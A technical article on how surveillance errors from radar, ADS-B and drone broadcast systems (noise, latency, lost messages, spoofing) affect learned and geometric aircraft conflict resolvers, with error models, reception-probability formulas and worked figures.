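# Noisy, delayed and missing surveillance data in neural aircraft conflict resolution

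## How a learned conflict resolver receives its picture of the traffic

Aircraft conflict resolution means changing the speed, heading or altitude of aircraft in flight so that no two come too close together. Human air traffic controllers do this for airliners, but planners expect more delivery drones and air taxis than controllers could handle. For some years, researchers have been training neural networks to do the job. They usually train these networks, called learned resolvers, with reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in a simulator.

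A learned resolver's only information about the traffic is a list of numbers, mostly positions, speeds and headings, supplied by surveillance equipment. Radar measures positions from the ground. With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), each aircraft computes its own position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it by radio. Remote ID and ADS-L are lighter systems of the same kind for drones. All of these systems supply positions that are slightly wrong and slightly old, and sometimes they supply none. Most learned resolvers, however, train in simulators that supply exact positions. How much this difference matters depends partly on how the network receives and processes the numbers.

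### Separation and conflict

The separation minimum is the distance that two aircraft must keep, and a loss of separation is a breach of it. *Effect of ADS-B Limitations and Inaccuracies on CD&R Performance* (Langejan, 2016), a Delft thesis on conflict detection and resolution (CD&R), uses the usual minimums for airliners en route of 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft lose separation only if they breach both at once. Drones fly much closer together. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) gives each one a protected zone with a radius of 50 metres. A horizontal position error of 10 metres is about a thousandth of the airliner minimum and a fifth of the drone one.

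A conflict is a prediction: two aircraft will lose separation if neither does anything. The simplest way to predict is to extend each aircraft's present velocity in a straight line. If $\mathbf{d}$ is the intruder's position relative to the ownship (the aircraft under control) and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity, the two are closest after

$$t_{\text{CPA}} = -\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad d_{\text{CPA}} = |\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{v}\,t_{\text{CPA}}|,$$

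where CPA stands for closest point of approach. There is a horizontal conflict if $d_{\text{CPA}}$ is below the separation minimum and the breach falls within the look-ahead time. Langejan uses a look-ahead of five minutes, in which two airliners flying head-on at 800 km/h close a gap of 72 nautical miles.

The time is shorter for drones. In the NASA study *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025), the resolver acts between three minutes and one minute before a near mid-air collision (NMAC), after which a separate detect-and-avoid system takes over. The NMAC threshold is 100 metres in several drone studies, while *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2024) uses 500 feet horizontally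 and 100 feet vertically for air taxis over New York.

### An en route resolver and its training

*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) describes a resolver that is simple enough to follow from end to end. Every aircraft flies a fixed route across an en route sector where the routes intersect, and the resolver can change only speed. The network is a slightly modified version of the one in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020). Guo and colleagues add a safety module that takes a vote over several disturbed copies of the input.

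Reinforcement learning needs only a few terms here. The observation is the list of numbers that the network receives about the ownship and the intruders, the other aircraft it must avoid. The policy is the rule, stored in the network's weights, that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. There are three actions: slow down, hold speed and speed up. After each action the simulator computes a reward. With $d$ as the distance in nautical miles to the closest intruder, the part of the reward that concerns separation is

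$$R(s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } d<3\\ -\alpha+\delta d & \text{if } 3\le d<10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and any change of speed costs a further small amount $\psi$, so that the network does not learn to fiddle with the throttle. Guo and colleagues write "conflict" for any distance under 3 nautical miles, which is the event that Langejan calls a loss of separation. The middle line is supposed to be a mild penalty that fades with distance. (The 2020 paper lists $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which would make it a bonus if $d$ is in nautical miles, so either there is a misprint or the code rescales the distance.)

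An episode is one run of the simulator, from the first aircraft's entry until every aircraft has left the sector or lost separation. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode,

$$E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less. With one decision every 12 seconds, a penalty five minutes away still carries 78% of its weight, so the network has reason to act early. All the aircraft share a single network, and two aircraft that come too close both take the penalty, which pushes the policy towards cooperation.

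With exact data and after 100,000 training episodes, the resolver of Brittain, Yang and Wei guided nearly all of the 30 aircraft through each of three sectors without a loss of separation, over 200 test episodes per sector. With random actions, between 10 and 18 aircraft got through on average.

### One decision cycle

A cycle begins with new position reports. Guo and colleagues set its length at 12 seconds because en route radar gives a new position that often. Their simulation matches radar only in this interval, since its positions are exact and current at the moment of decision. *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019), which describes an earlier resolver of the same family, had already set the cycle at 12 seconds so that the traffic would change noticeably between decisions.

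Next, software builds the observation. For the ownship it holds

- location
- distance to the exit from the sector
- speed and acceleration
- heading

and for each intruder

- location
- speed and acceleration
- heading
- distance from the ownship
- distance from the ownship to the intersection of the two routes
- distance from the intruder to that intersection.

The distances are calculated from positions, so one wrong position makes several values wrong. An error in an intruder's reported position affects its location, its distance from the ownship and its distance to the intersection. An error in the ownship's position affects more values, because it also changes two of the distances in every intruder's entry.

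Positions can also determine which aircraft are on the list of intruders. Brittain, Yang and Wei include an intruder only if it is on the ownship's route or a conflicting one, and they drop an aircraft on a conflicting route once it reaches the intersection. A fairly small position error along the route near the intersection could therefore remove an aircraft that still matters or keep one that no longer does.

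The network turns the observation into three probabilities, the resolver selects an action, and the aircraft flies on for 12 seconds before the cycle repeats with a new observation. At 800 km/h, the aircraft covers 1.4 nautical miles in that time, nearly half the separation minimum. Because the network keeps no record of the previous observation, it cannot detect that an intruder has jumped sideways by an impossible distance since the last report. A person watching a radar screen might well catch the jump.

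Other resolvers follow the same cycle with different inputs and actions. The one for New York air taxis decides every 4 seconds, can also choose to climb or descend, and includes its previous action in its observation. NASA's drone resolver takes ten numbers as input and chooses among 91 headings, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right in one-degree steps. Three of these inputs are the predicted time to the conflict and the two coordinates of its location. A conflict detector computes these three, so a surveillance error can reach the network both through the raw positions and through the prediction.

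### Attention over a varying number of intruders

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, but the number of aircraft in a sector varies. Earlier resolvers included only the *N* closest intruders, or fed intruders one at a time, nearest last, into a network that remembers earlier inputs. Both methods rank intruders by distance, which can be a poor measure of importance. A nearby intruder may cross the intersection long before the ownship gets there, while a more distant one arrives at the same time as the ownship.

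Brittain, Yang and Wei use an attention network instead, which learns how much each intruder should count. First a layer of the network converts the ownship's numbers into a vector $s$, and another converts each intruder's numbers into a vector $h_i$ of fixed length. A learned matrix $W_1$ then gives every intruder a score, and the scores become weights that add up to one:

$$\text{score}_i = s^{\top}W_1h_i, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{e^{\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\text{score}_j}}.$$

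The weighted sum $c=\sum_i \eta_i h_i$ has the same number of entries however many intruders there are. The network transforms this sum once more, joins it to the ownship's vector, and passes the result through two layers of 256 units to the output. According to *AAM-Gym* (2022), which describes a software testbed for air taxi research, the advantage of this design is that the network can give more weight to the intruders that may breach separation.

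Because the weights add up to one, each intruder's weight depends on all the others. If three intruders score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a false report adds a fourth aircraft with a score of 3, that aircraft gets a weight of 0.64, and the top intruder's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.24, although nothing about that intruder has changed. A missing aircraft is even harder to detect from the result, because the sum has one fewer term but the result has its usual length and no gap.

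### Exact states from the simulator

BlueSky, the simulator behind most of these studies, is a free, open-source program from Delft University of Technology. *BlueSky ATC Simulator Project* (Hoekstra and Ellerbroek, 2016) describes it as a common tool to help researchers compare results. It was designed to be fast and easy to modify, and could simulate 600 to 800 aircraft at once on an ordinary PC. Part of the speed comes from storing each property, such as latitude or longitude, in one array for all aircraft, so that a single operation updates the whole array.

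A researcher who reads BlueSky's arrays at a given time step gets the true state of every aircraft at that instant. BlueSky provides this information by default, and Guo and colleagues mention how easy it is to obtain. BlueSky's own conflict detection module also used true states when Langejan started working with it.

Putting realistic surveillance into the simulator takes extra work. With true states, $N$ aircraft need $N$ records. With ADS-B, each aircraft has its own collection of the latest reports it has managed to receive from each of the others, so the program must keep something like $N \times N$ records, no two rows necessarily alike. Langejan's ADS-B module took 0.038 seconds to run with 75 aircraft and 2.3 seconds with 600. That is a nuisance in a single simulation. It would be a serious cost in reinforcement learning, which repeats the calculation over many thousands of episodes,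 and it is probably one reason why the exact default has lasted. (A model that only adds random error to positions is much cheaper.)

There are strong reasons to train in a simulator. An untrained network acts more or less at random, which would be unsafe with real aircraft. Air taxi traffic hardly exists yet, so there are few records to learn from, and, as Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden point out, simulation allows the study of situations too dangerous to stage. It also provides a large amount of experience; their network trained on 2.36 billion steps. Ready-made training environments have made simulator training easier. *BlueSky-Gym* (Groot, Leto and colleagues, 2024) introduced seven, built on BlueSky.

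Training in simulation does not require exact data, and papers that assume it often do so in a single sentence of the problem statement. Brittain, Yang and Wei assume that each aircraft has access to the position and dynamics of all intruders, for example through ADS-B. Langejan complained in 2016 that most research on conflict resolution assumed perfect information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (2025), Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues still found that most work left out sensor error, which they called unrealistic. One exception is Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, who tested their air taxi resolver with noisy positions and with aircraft that received no intruder data, but left latency (the age of the data) for later work.

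### On the ground and on board

Where a resolver runs determines which surveillance errors it receives. A resolver on the ground can work from one shared track picture, which a surveillance system assembles from radar or from the reports of many aircraft. *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues, 2026) studies a central manager of this kind, which merges drones into a stream for landing. If the shared picture puts an aircraft 100 metres too far north, every decision about that aircraft uses the same wrong position, so the decisions may be bad but are at least consistent with one another.

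An onboard resolver works from the broadcasts its own aircraft has received. Brittain, Yang and Wei propose this arrangement, with a copy of the same network in every aircraft. Two aircraft in conflict can then have different pictures of the traffic. Aircraft A may have a recent report of aircraft B, while B has an old report of A or none. Manoeuvres that would have been compatible if both aircraft had the same picture may then conflict. Training on exact states doesn't expose the network to this problem, because every aircraft's observation in that training comes from the same arrays.

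In both arrangements the input can be inaccurate, late, absent or false. An inaccurate report comes from a real aircraft at the right time, but its numbers are somewhat wrong. Positions from satellite navigation are usually off by metres. A late report was right when the aircraft sent it. A position one second old is 222 metres behind an airliner at 800 km/h, and 20 metres behind a drone at 20 metres per second.

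The effect of a missing report depends on the software around the network. If the software keeps the aircraft's last known position, the missing report becomes a delayed one, and the delay grows until the next message arrives. If the software deletes the aircraft, the network receives the same observation as if the aircraft were not there.

False data come from an attacker who wants the resolver to make mistakes. In spoofing, the attacker may broadcast reports of an aircraft that does not exist, or transmit false satellite signals so that a real aircraft computes and broadcasts the wrong position. Random errors tend to scatter around the truth from one report to the next, whereas a spoofer can move a false aircraft smoothly along a believable track.

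## What errors real surveillance data contain

Radar, ADS-B and the drone systems obtain positions in different ways, so their data have different faults. The important figures for each are the position and velocity errors, the update interval (the time between successive reports on the same aircraft), the latency, and the probability that a report goes missing.

### Radar

A radar works out an aircraft's distance from the travel time of a signal, and its direction from where the antenna is pointing. The error in distance is about the same at any range, but an angular error shifts the measured position farther sideways the farther away the aircraft is. An error of 0.1 degrees shifts it by 130 metres for an aircraft 40 nautical miles away, and by 650 metres for one 200 nautical miles away.

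This is one reason the separation minimum can depend on distance from the antenna. An earlier edition of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules allowed 3 nautical miles of separation within 40 nautical miles of one type of terminal radar and required 5 beyond that. The limit was 60 nautical miles for another, similar type. Thompson, Andrews and colleagues studied for the same agency how accurate surveillance must be for each minimum (*Required Surveillance Performance Accuracy to Support 3-Mile and 5-Mile Separation*, 2006).

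No single accuracy figure covers all radars. Under the UK CAA's *Surveillance data performance requirements*, each air navigation service provider defines its own requirements for accuracy and timeliness and verifies that its systems meet them. Anyone adding radar noise to a simulator therefore has to pick a figure for a particular installation.

The update interval is mostly the time the antenna takes to turn. Alford's *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance* sets a maximum measurement interval of 8 seconds for 5-nautical-mile separation and recommends 6 seconds. Guo and colleagues used 12 seconds for en route radar, and terminal radars turn about once every 5 seconds. An airliner at 800 km/h covers 0.96 nautical miles in 8 seconds. If the resolver uses the last reported position, that position is off by this distance just before the next report arrives, and by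 twice as much if one report is missed.

Software can remove most of this error in straight flight by moving the aircraft forward along its velocity. But a surveillance radar of this kind has to estimate velocity from successive positions. If two positions taken $T$ seconds apart have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the velocity error has standard deviation

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{T}.$$

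If position errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma = 100$ metres and positions arrive every $T = 8$ seconds, a velocity estimated from two successive positions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\sigma/T$, or about 18 metres per second. In every tracker, using more positions reduces this noise but makes the estimate slower to follow a turn. The European specification treats ground speed and track direction as optional, as Alford notes, but a learned resolver needs both.

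The specification also covers missed reports that cluster into long gaps, false target reports, and false tracks close to real ones, so phantom aircraft can appear without an attack. Providers measure all these errors at the controller's display, so the results include processing delays. An assessment of real traffic should contain at least 36,000 measurement intervals. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, opened a second edition of the specification for comment until 26 August 2026, according to its *Consultation* page.

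### ADS-B

Because ADS-B positions come from satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is one system), their error doesn't grow with distance from the receiver. The US requirements stand in *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* of the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations:

- position accuracy better than 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres)
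- velocity accuracy better than 10 metres per second
- a containment radius below 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres), with a probability of at most one in ten million, per hour or per sample, that the position error exceeds it
- at most 2.0 seconds from measuring a position to transmitting it
- at least one report of position and velocity per second in flight.

Accuracy describes the typical error in a reported position, and the containment radius describes how large that error can get without a warning. Each aircraft broadcasts codes for both, so a receiver can in principle give less weight to an unreliable position. The inputs listed above for learned resolvers do not include these codes.

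The latency limit allows an aircraft to leave up to 0.6 seconds of delay uncorrected. It must correct for any delay beyond that by extrapolating its position to the moment of transmission. At 800 km/h, an uncorrected delay of 0.6 seconds produces an error of 133 metres, which is more than the position accuracy limit. The error is always in the same direction, because the reported position is behind the aircraft.

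According to MITRE, a US research organisation, analysts derived these ADS-B requirements for separation by comparing collision risk under ADS-B with the risk under radar. The requirements are a standard for air traffic control with human controllers and were not based on what a neural network can tolerate.

Equipment in service is usually more accurate than the minimum standards require. *Effect of ADS-B Characteristics on Airborne Conflict Detection and Resolution* (Langejan, Sunil and colleagues, 2016) lists three contributions to the position error. GPS is accurate to 7.8 metres 95% of the time, rounding of latitude and longitude adds 9 to 17 metres, and an assumed latency of 20 milliseconds adds 4.4 metres at 800 km/h. As a worst case, the paper uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 metres. For equipment that only just meets the minimum standards, it uses 50 metres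 for position, 10 metres per second for velocity and 3 degrees for heading.

The 30-metre figure looks cautious compared with the separate contributions, but the 20-millisecond delay does not. The US rule allows an uncorrected delay thirty times as long, and Langejan and colleagues leave other delays out of their study.

### The chance of receiving an ADS-B report

An aircraft transmits its position and velocity twice a second each, but a receiver misses some of these messages. Langejan and colleagues model the loss with two factors, one for distance and one for interference.

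The distance factor starts from the weakening of radio signals in free space. Received power in decibels falls with distance $r$ as

$$S(r) = S_1 - 20\log_{10} r,$$

where $S_1$ is the power received at one nautical mile. Let $S_0$ be the power at which reception stops altogether and $r_0$ the distance at which this happens. The model assumes that the chance of decoding a message rises with power above $S_0$:

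$$P = 1 - 10^{-k(S-S_0)/20}.$$

Because $S(r) - S_0 = 20\log_{10}(r_0/r)$, substitution gives

$$P(r) = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{r_0}\right)^{k}, \qquad r \le r_0.$$

The constant $k$ comes from the equipment standard. A receiver must decode at least 99% of messages that are 3 decibels above a reference power, and at least 15% of those 3 decibels below it. The chances of missing a message are then 0.01 and 0.85, and they lie 6 decibels apart, so

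$$\frac{0.85}{0.01} = 10^{6k/20}, \qquad k = \frac{\log_{10} 85}{0.3} = 6.43.$$

Because the exponent is so large, the probability of reception stays close to 1 over most of the range and then falls steeply. For a receiver that just meets the minimum standard, $r_0$ is 95 nautical miles, and the formula gives a probability of 0.999 at 30 nautical miles, 0.95 at 60, 0.67 at 80 and 0.29 at 90. Measurements suggest a longer range of about 200 nautical miles, which would raise the probability at 60 nautical miles to above 0.999.

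Interference arises because all aircraft transmit on the same frequency without coordination, and two messages that overlap can garble each other. If $N$ aircraft each send $F$ messages a second at random moments, and a message lasts $\tau$ seconds, the chance that no other message begins during that time is

$$P_I = e^{-NF\tau}.$$

If 100 aircraft each send 6.4 messages a second, and each message lasts 120 microseconds, the exponent is 0.077 and the factor is 0.93. Multiplying this by the distance factor of 0.95 gives a reception probability of 0.88 at 60 nautical miles. The full model also counts signals from collision-avoidance equipment, which lower the probability somewhat, and scales the number of interfering aircraft with distance.

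The 6.4 messages include one surface position message a second, which an aircraft in flight has no reason to send. Leaving it out raises the interference factor from 0.93 to 0.94. But a message that began up to 120 microseconds earlier also overlaps, so the vulnerable time is $2\tau$, which lowers the original 0.93 to 0.86. This second correction is larger, so the simple formula is probably too optimistic for receivers that cannot separate overlapping messages. Some receivers can, at least partly, and Langejan and colleagues represent these by halving the message length.

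Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, in *Modelling ADS-B Reception Probability Using OpenSky Data*, estimated real reception from 2022 records from OpenSky, a network of ground receivers. Receivers don't log the messages they miss, so the estimate relies on the gaps between the messages they received. An aircraft sends its position about every half second, so the gaps cluster around 0.5, 1, 1.5 seconds and so on. The share of gaps near 0.5 seconds estimates the chance of receiving any one message. At a receiver in Delft it was 69%, well below the 88% calculated above, though the distances and traffic were different.

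Models of the formula's type generally fit the data poorly. Over 23 receivers, the model that Langejan and colleagues built on had a typical error (root mean square) of 23.6 percentage points. Refitting its exponents to the data reduced this to 19.4, and a different model adapted from research on car-to-car radio reached 13.1. Reception fell with distance and traffic, as expected. It also dipped within about 5 nautical miles of the receiver, because an ordinary ADS-B antenna picks up little from directly above. Reception also depended on the type of receiver, which no formula based only on distance and traffic can capture.

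These were ground receivers, and only about 1% of the European ones had coverage uniform enough to use. An aircraft at cruising altitude has fewer obstacles around it but can receive signals from more transmitters, so air-to-air reception could be better or worse.

If losses were independent and each message had probability $p$ of being received, the chance that the first success came on attempt $i$ would be $p(1-p)^{i-1}$. For $p = 0.69$, the chance of receiving no position for a full second is then about 9%, and the average gap is 0.72 seconds, still far shorter than a radar scan. The Delft data probably contain more long gaps than independent losses would produce. Rahman and colleagues label one set of percentages observed and another predicted, but the "observed" values for the third to sixth bunches match the formula exactly, so the labels appear to be swapped. If so, gaps of about 2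 to 3 seconds made up 5.5% of the total, compared with 2.8% for independent losses. That would mean missed messages tend to come in runs, for instance while something blocks the signal.

### Remote ID and ADS-L in cities

Airliners have radar as an independent check, but small drones depend on shared Remote ID or ADS-L broadcasts (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*). A bad satellite receiver on one drone therefore affects its own observations and those of every drone nearby.

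The main difficulty in cities is multipath, in which satellite signals bounce off buildings. A reflected signal travels farther than a direct one, so the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite. Zongo and colleagues put the resulting errors at 10 to 60 metres, citing two studies from Columbus, Ohio. Both studies used a car with a commercial receiver on eight laps of the city centre.

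In *Multipath Mitigation via Clustering for Position Estimation Refinement in Urban Environments*, Gutierrez, Gilabert and colleagues used all available satellites and measured a mean horizontal position error of 11.8 metres over the whole route and 18.5 metres between tall buildings. Over the whole route, 95% of errors were below 45.5 metres, and the largest was 206 metres. They reduced the mean error between tall buildings to 2.4 metres by excluding satellites hidden behind buildings and then looking for agreement among the rest. But this method took 6.25 seconds of computing per position, during which a drone at 20 metres per second flies 125 metres.

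Peretic, Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of GNSS Multipath Errors in Urban Canyons*, measured the error in the distance to each satellite, rather than in the receiver's position. For satellites in direct view, the errors were roughly normal and centred on zero. For hidden satellites, most errors fell between −25 and 100 metres, with a long tail on the positive side, and errors of 20 to 60 metres were more common where the buildings were taller. A receiver combines many such distances into one position, which can be more or less accurate than any single distance. So 60 metres is a reasonable figure for the error at a bad moment in a city, and about 20 metres for an ordinary moment between tall buildings. A drone above the rooftops should have smaller errors than a car in the street, but one descending to a doorstep might not.

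Zongo and colleagues assume errors of up to 2 metres per second in velocity and up to 5 degrees in heading. Their simulation does not model delay, lost messages or the different arrival times of Remote ID reports from different drones.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming masks satellite signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position or computes a poor one. This degrades both ADS-B and Remote ID, because they depend on that position. Radar measures an aircraft's position without using the aircraft's satellite receiver, so jamming or spoofing satellite signals does not affect it.

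Interference is a regular problem for airlines near some war zones but rare in much other airspace, so an average over all flights would describe few of them. Zongo and colleagues cite success rates of 5 to 40% for spoofing attacks in field demonstrations, but these rates don't measure how often anyone attempts an attack.

The quality codes in ADS-B give limited protection against bad position data. The US rule allows an aircraft up to 10 seconds to broadcast a change in its accuracy code and up to 12 seconds for a change in its containment radius. A position just degraded by jamming can therefore carry a good code for nearly as long as a radar scan takes. Successful spoofing may not change the codes at all, because the receiver processes the false signals as genuine.

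### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Two errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm, depending on how they change over time. If errors in successive reports are independent, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ of them has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging nine reports therefore reduces a standard deviation of 30 metres to 10 metres, provided the software first allows for the aircraft's motion between reports. Collecting nine positions takes about four seconds with ADS-B and over a minute and a half with a radar that reports every 12 seconds.

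A constant error, or bias, $b$ stays in the average however many reports go into it:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

Averaging position reports reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. If each report has a 20-metre bias and an independent random error of 30 metres, the root-mean-square error is 36 metres for one report, 22 metres for the average of nine and 20 metres for the average of a hundred. Uncorrected ADS-B latency acts as a bias of this kind as long as the aircraft holds its speed and course.

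Slowly drifting errors fall in between. If the correlation between one error and the next is 0.9 and fades geometrically with each further report, a hundred reports are worth about six independent ones. Their average is then off by 12 metres, compared with 3 if the errors were independent. Multipath errors are correlated in this way because the buildings that reflect the signal don't move. When Peretic and colleagues' test car stood in traffic, its receiver locked onto a reflection from one satellite, and the measured distance to that satellite stayed wrong by about 75 metres. Waiting for more data would not have helped, and a hovering drone could have the same problem.

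Drift can also look like motion. If a sideways position error grows by 60 metres in 30 seconds, a tracker may infer a false sideways speed of 2 metres per second. Alford similarly warns that a run of errors in the same direction may invalidate human controllers' predictions.

Correlation between aircraft can be a help, however, because conflict resolution depends on relative position. If two aircraft have errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ with correlation $\rho$, the error in their relative position is

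$$\sigma_{\text{rel}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

If each aircraft's position error is 30 metres, the error in their separation is 42 metres when the two errors are independent and 13 metres when their correlation is $\rho = 0.9$. Two aircraft tracked by the same radar share some of its bias, and the shared part largely cancels when they are close together. This cancellation is lost when the aircraft are tracked by different radars. *Analysis and Comparison of Separation Measurement Errors* (Thompson, 2002) analyses separation errors for a single radar and for a display that combines several. For drones in neighbouring streets, the errors probably cancel little, since each drone receives different reflections.

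Most simulations of noisy surveillance draw an independent random error at every step. Such errors are the easiest to average out, but urban multipath produces errors that are correlated from one step to the next.

### Errors as a fraction of the separation minimum

The table compares the position errors above with the airliner minimum of 5 nautical miles and two distances common in drone studies.

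| Horizontal position error | Source | Metres | Share of 5 NM | Share of 100 m | Share of 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS in the open, 95% bound | Langejan and colleagues | 7.8 | 0.08% | 8% | 16% |
| Mean between tall buildings | Gutierrez and colleagues | 18.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 37% |
| ADS-B, standard deviation | Langejan and colleagues | 30 | 0.3% | 30% | 60% |
| City route, 95% bound | Gutierrez and colleagues | 45.5 | 0.5% | 46% | 91% |
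| Limit in the US ADS-B rule | eCFR | 93 | 1.0% | 93% | 185% |

For airliners, position error is close to negligible, and even the largest error the US rule allows is only a hundredth of the separation minimum. With a separation minimum of 50 metres, equipment that meets the rule could be wrong by nearly twice the minimum.

For airliners, velocity errors matter more than position errors, because a conflict detector multiplies them by the look-ahead time. A sideways error of 10 metres per second, the limit in the US rule, becomes 3 kilometres after five minutes, or 32% of the 5-nautical-mile separation minimum. For a drone, an error of 2 metres per second becomes 120 metres in one minute, more than twice a 50-metre minimum. The resulting errors in predicted position shrink as the aircraft approach each other and less time remains, so a resolver that can delay or revise its decision has some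 protection.

One can also reverse the calculation to find the minimum separation that a given error would allow, as Kim, Nam and colleagues did for air taxis in *Framework for Determining Lateral Minimum Separation Distance Using ADS-B Information*. They assumed a navigation error of 25 metres in the city, plus 15 metres for imperfect flying, and allowed at most one fatal accident in a billion hours. They divided the containment radius of 185 metres by 5.33, the factor for its one-in-ten-million risk, to get an error of 35 metres per aircraft and 49 metres in the distance between two.

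The resulting minimum distance from an aircraft's planned path to the edge of its reserved space was 128 metres, so two neighbouring paths would be twice that distance apart. Tightening the containment radius to 75 metres lowered the minimum to 105 metres, and also making ADS-B failures a hundred times rarer lowered it to 88 metres. Although Kim and colleagues assume that the aircraft avoids every conflict it detects, their smallest figure is still well above the 50 metres that some drone studies use.

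## How input errors affect geometric conflict resolution

Researchers built geometric conflict resolvers long before they trained neural networks for the task, and many still build them. A geometric resolver takes the same kind of positions and velocities as a learned one but applies a fixed formula to them, so one can calculate how a given surveillance error changes the manoeuvre. It is also a natural baseline, because a learned resolver that handles bad data worse than a short formula would be hard to justify.

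### Errors in the predicted miss distance

The formula for the closest point of approach follows from the distance between two aircraft that keep their present velocities. With relative position $\mathbf{d}$ and relative velocity $\mathbf{v}$, the squared distance after a time $t$ is

$$|\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{v}t|^2 = |\mathbf{d}|^2 + 2t\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v} + t^2|\mathbf{v}|^2.$$

The squared distance $|\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{v}t|^2$ is smallest when its derivative, $2\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v} + 2t|\mathbf{v}|^2$, equals zero, which gives $t_{\text{CPA}} = -\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v}/|\mathbf{v}|^2$. Substituting this time into $\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{v}t$ removes the part of $\mathbf{d}$ that lies along $\mathbf{v}$ and leaves the miss vector $\mathbf{m} = \mathbf{d}+\mathbf{v}\,t_{\text{CPA}}$. This vector is perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, and its length is the predicted miss distance $d_{\text{CPA}}$.

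A position error at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$ therefore shifts the miss vector by the same distance, however far ahead the closest approach is. A position error along $\mathbf{v}$ changes the predicted time of closest approach but not the miss distance. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, for example, an error of 20 metres changes that time by 2 seconds.

A sideways velocity error $\delta v$ turns the whole predicted path, and the miss vector shifts by about $t_{\text{CPA}}\,\delta v$. If the sideways errors in relative position and relative velocity are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_v$, the predicted miss has a standard deviation of about

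$$\sigma_m = \sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + t_{\text{CPA}}^2\,\sigma_v^2}.$$

A velocity error of 1 metre per second shifts the predicted position by up to 300 metres over an airliner's five-minute look-ahead, which is about 3% of the 5-nautical-mile minimum separation. Over a drone's 15-second look-ahead, the same error shifts the prediction by up to 15 metres, which is 30% of a 50-metre minimum. Relative to the minimum separation, the drone's prediction error is about nine times larger, even though its look-ahead is one-twentieth as long.

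A resolver can allow for such errors by manoeuvring more than the prediction requires. In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation* (2024), the heading change an aircraft needs to stay 2 nautical miles from another grows significantly as velocity uncertainty increases.

### Detecting a conflict from inexact data

A conflict detector reports either a conflict or no conflict, so small errors matter most when the true situation is close to the boundary between the two. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* tested pairs of drones at that boundary, with a 50-metre minimum separation and a 15-second look-ahead. Each pair started exactly 15 seconds before a loss of separation, and each geometry was tested with 10,000 random errors. On average, the detector reported a conflict in 46.55% of cases with position errors and 48.25% with velocity errors.

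The result is below 50% because of the shape of the protected zone. The relative positions that lead to a breach within 15 seconds form a region with a rounded front edge, whose radius is the separation minimum $R$. The true position is exactly on this edge. Random errors are equally likely in every direction, but the edge curves away, so slightly fewer than half of them land inside. If the relative position has an error of standard deviation $s$ along each axis, the chance of detection is approximately

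$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{s}{2R\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The paper uses a position error of 6.127 metres per axis for each aircraft, so $s$ is 8.7 metres and the formula gives 46.5%. Its velocity error of 0.204 metres per second per axis becomes a relative position error of 4.3 metres after 15 seconds, which gives 48.3%. The edge has the same curvature everywhere, which would explain why the paper found no trend with heading or predicted miss distance.

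The position errors used are smaller than the paper describes. It describes 95% of reports as being within 30 metres of the truth, which requires a standard deviation of 12.3 metres per axis. (One passage gives 30 metres as the standard deviation.) The standard deviation used is half that, 6.127 metres, which puts 95% of reports within 15 metres. With the accuracy described, the chance of detection at the look-ahead limit would be about 43%, and the paper's other results for position errors would probably be somewhat worse too.

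A single miss at the look-ahead limit does little harm, because the detector tries again with every report. If $p_t$ is the chance of detection at time $t$, and the errors are independent from one report to the next, the chance that every attempt fails is

$$\prod_t (1-p_t).$$

In the paper's example, two drones would pass 45 metres apart, 5 metres less than the 50-metre minimum. The conflict goes undetected in 0.319% of cases with a look-ahead of 5 seconds, 0.089% with 6 seconds and 0.025% with 7. Each extra second multiplies the figure by about 0.28, which is the chance that the error makes a 45-metre separation appear greater than 50 metres. More severe conflicts almost never go undetected.

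This multiplication assumes that the errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If the same error lasted for the whole encounter, as it might with a satellite signal reflected off a building, the attempts would all succeed or all fail, and the chance of missing the conflict would stay at 28%.

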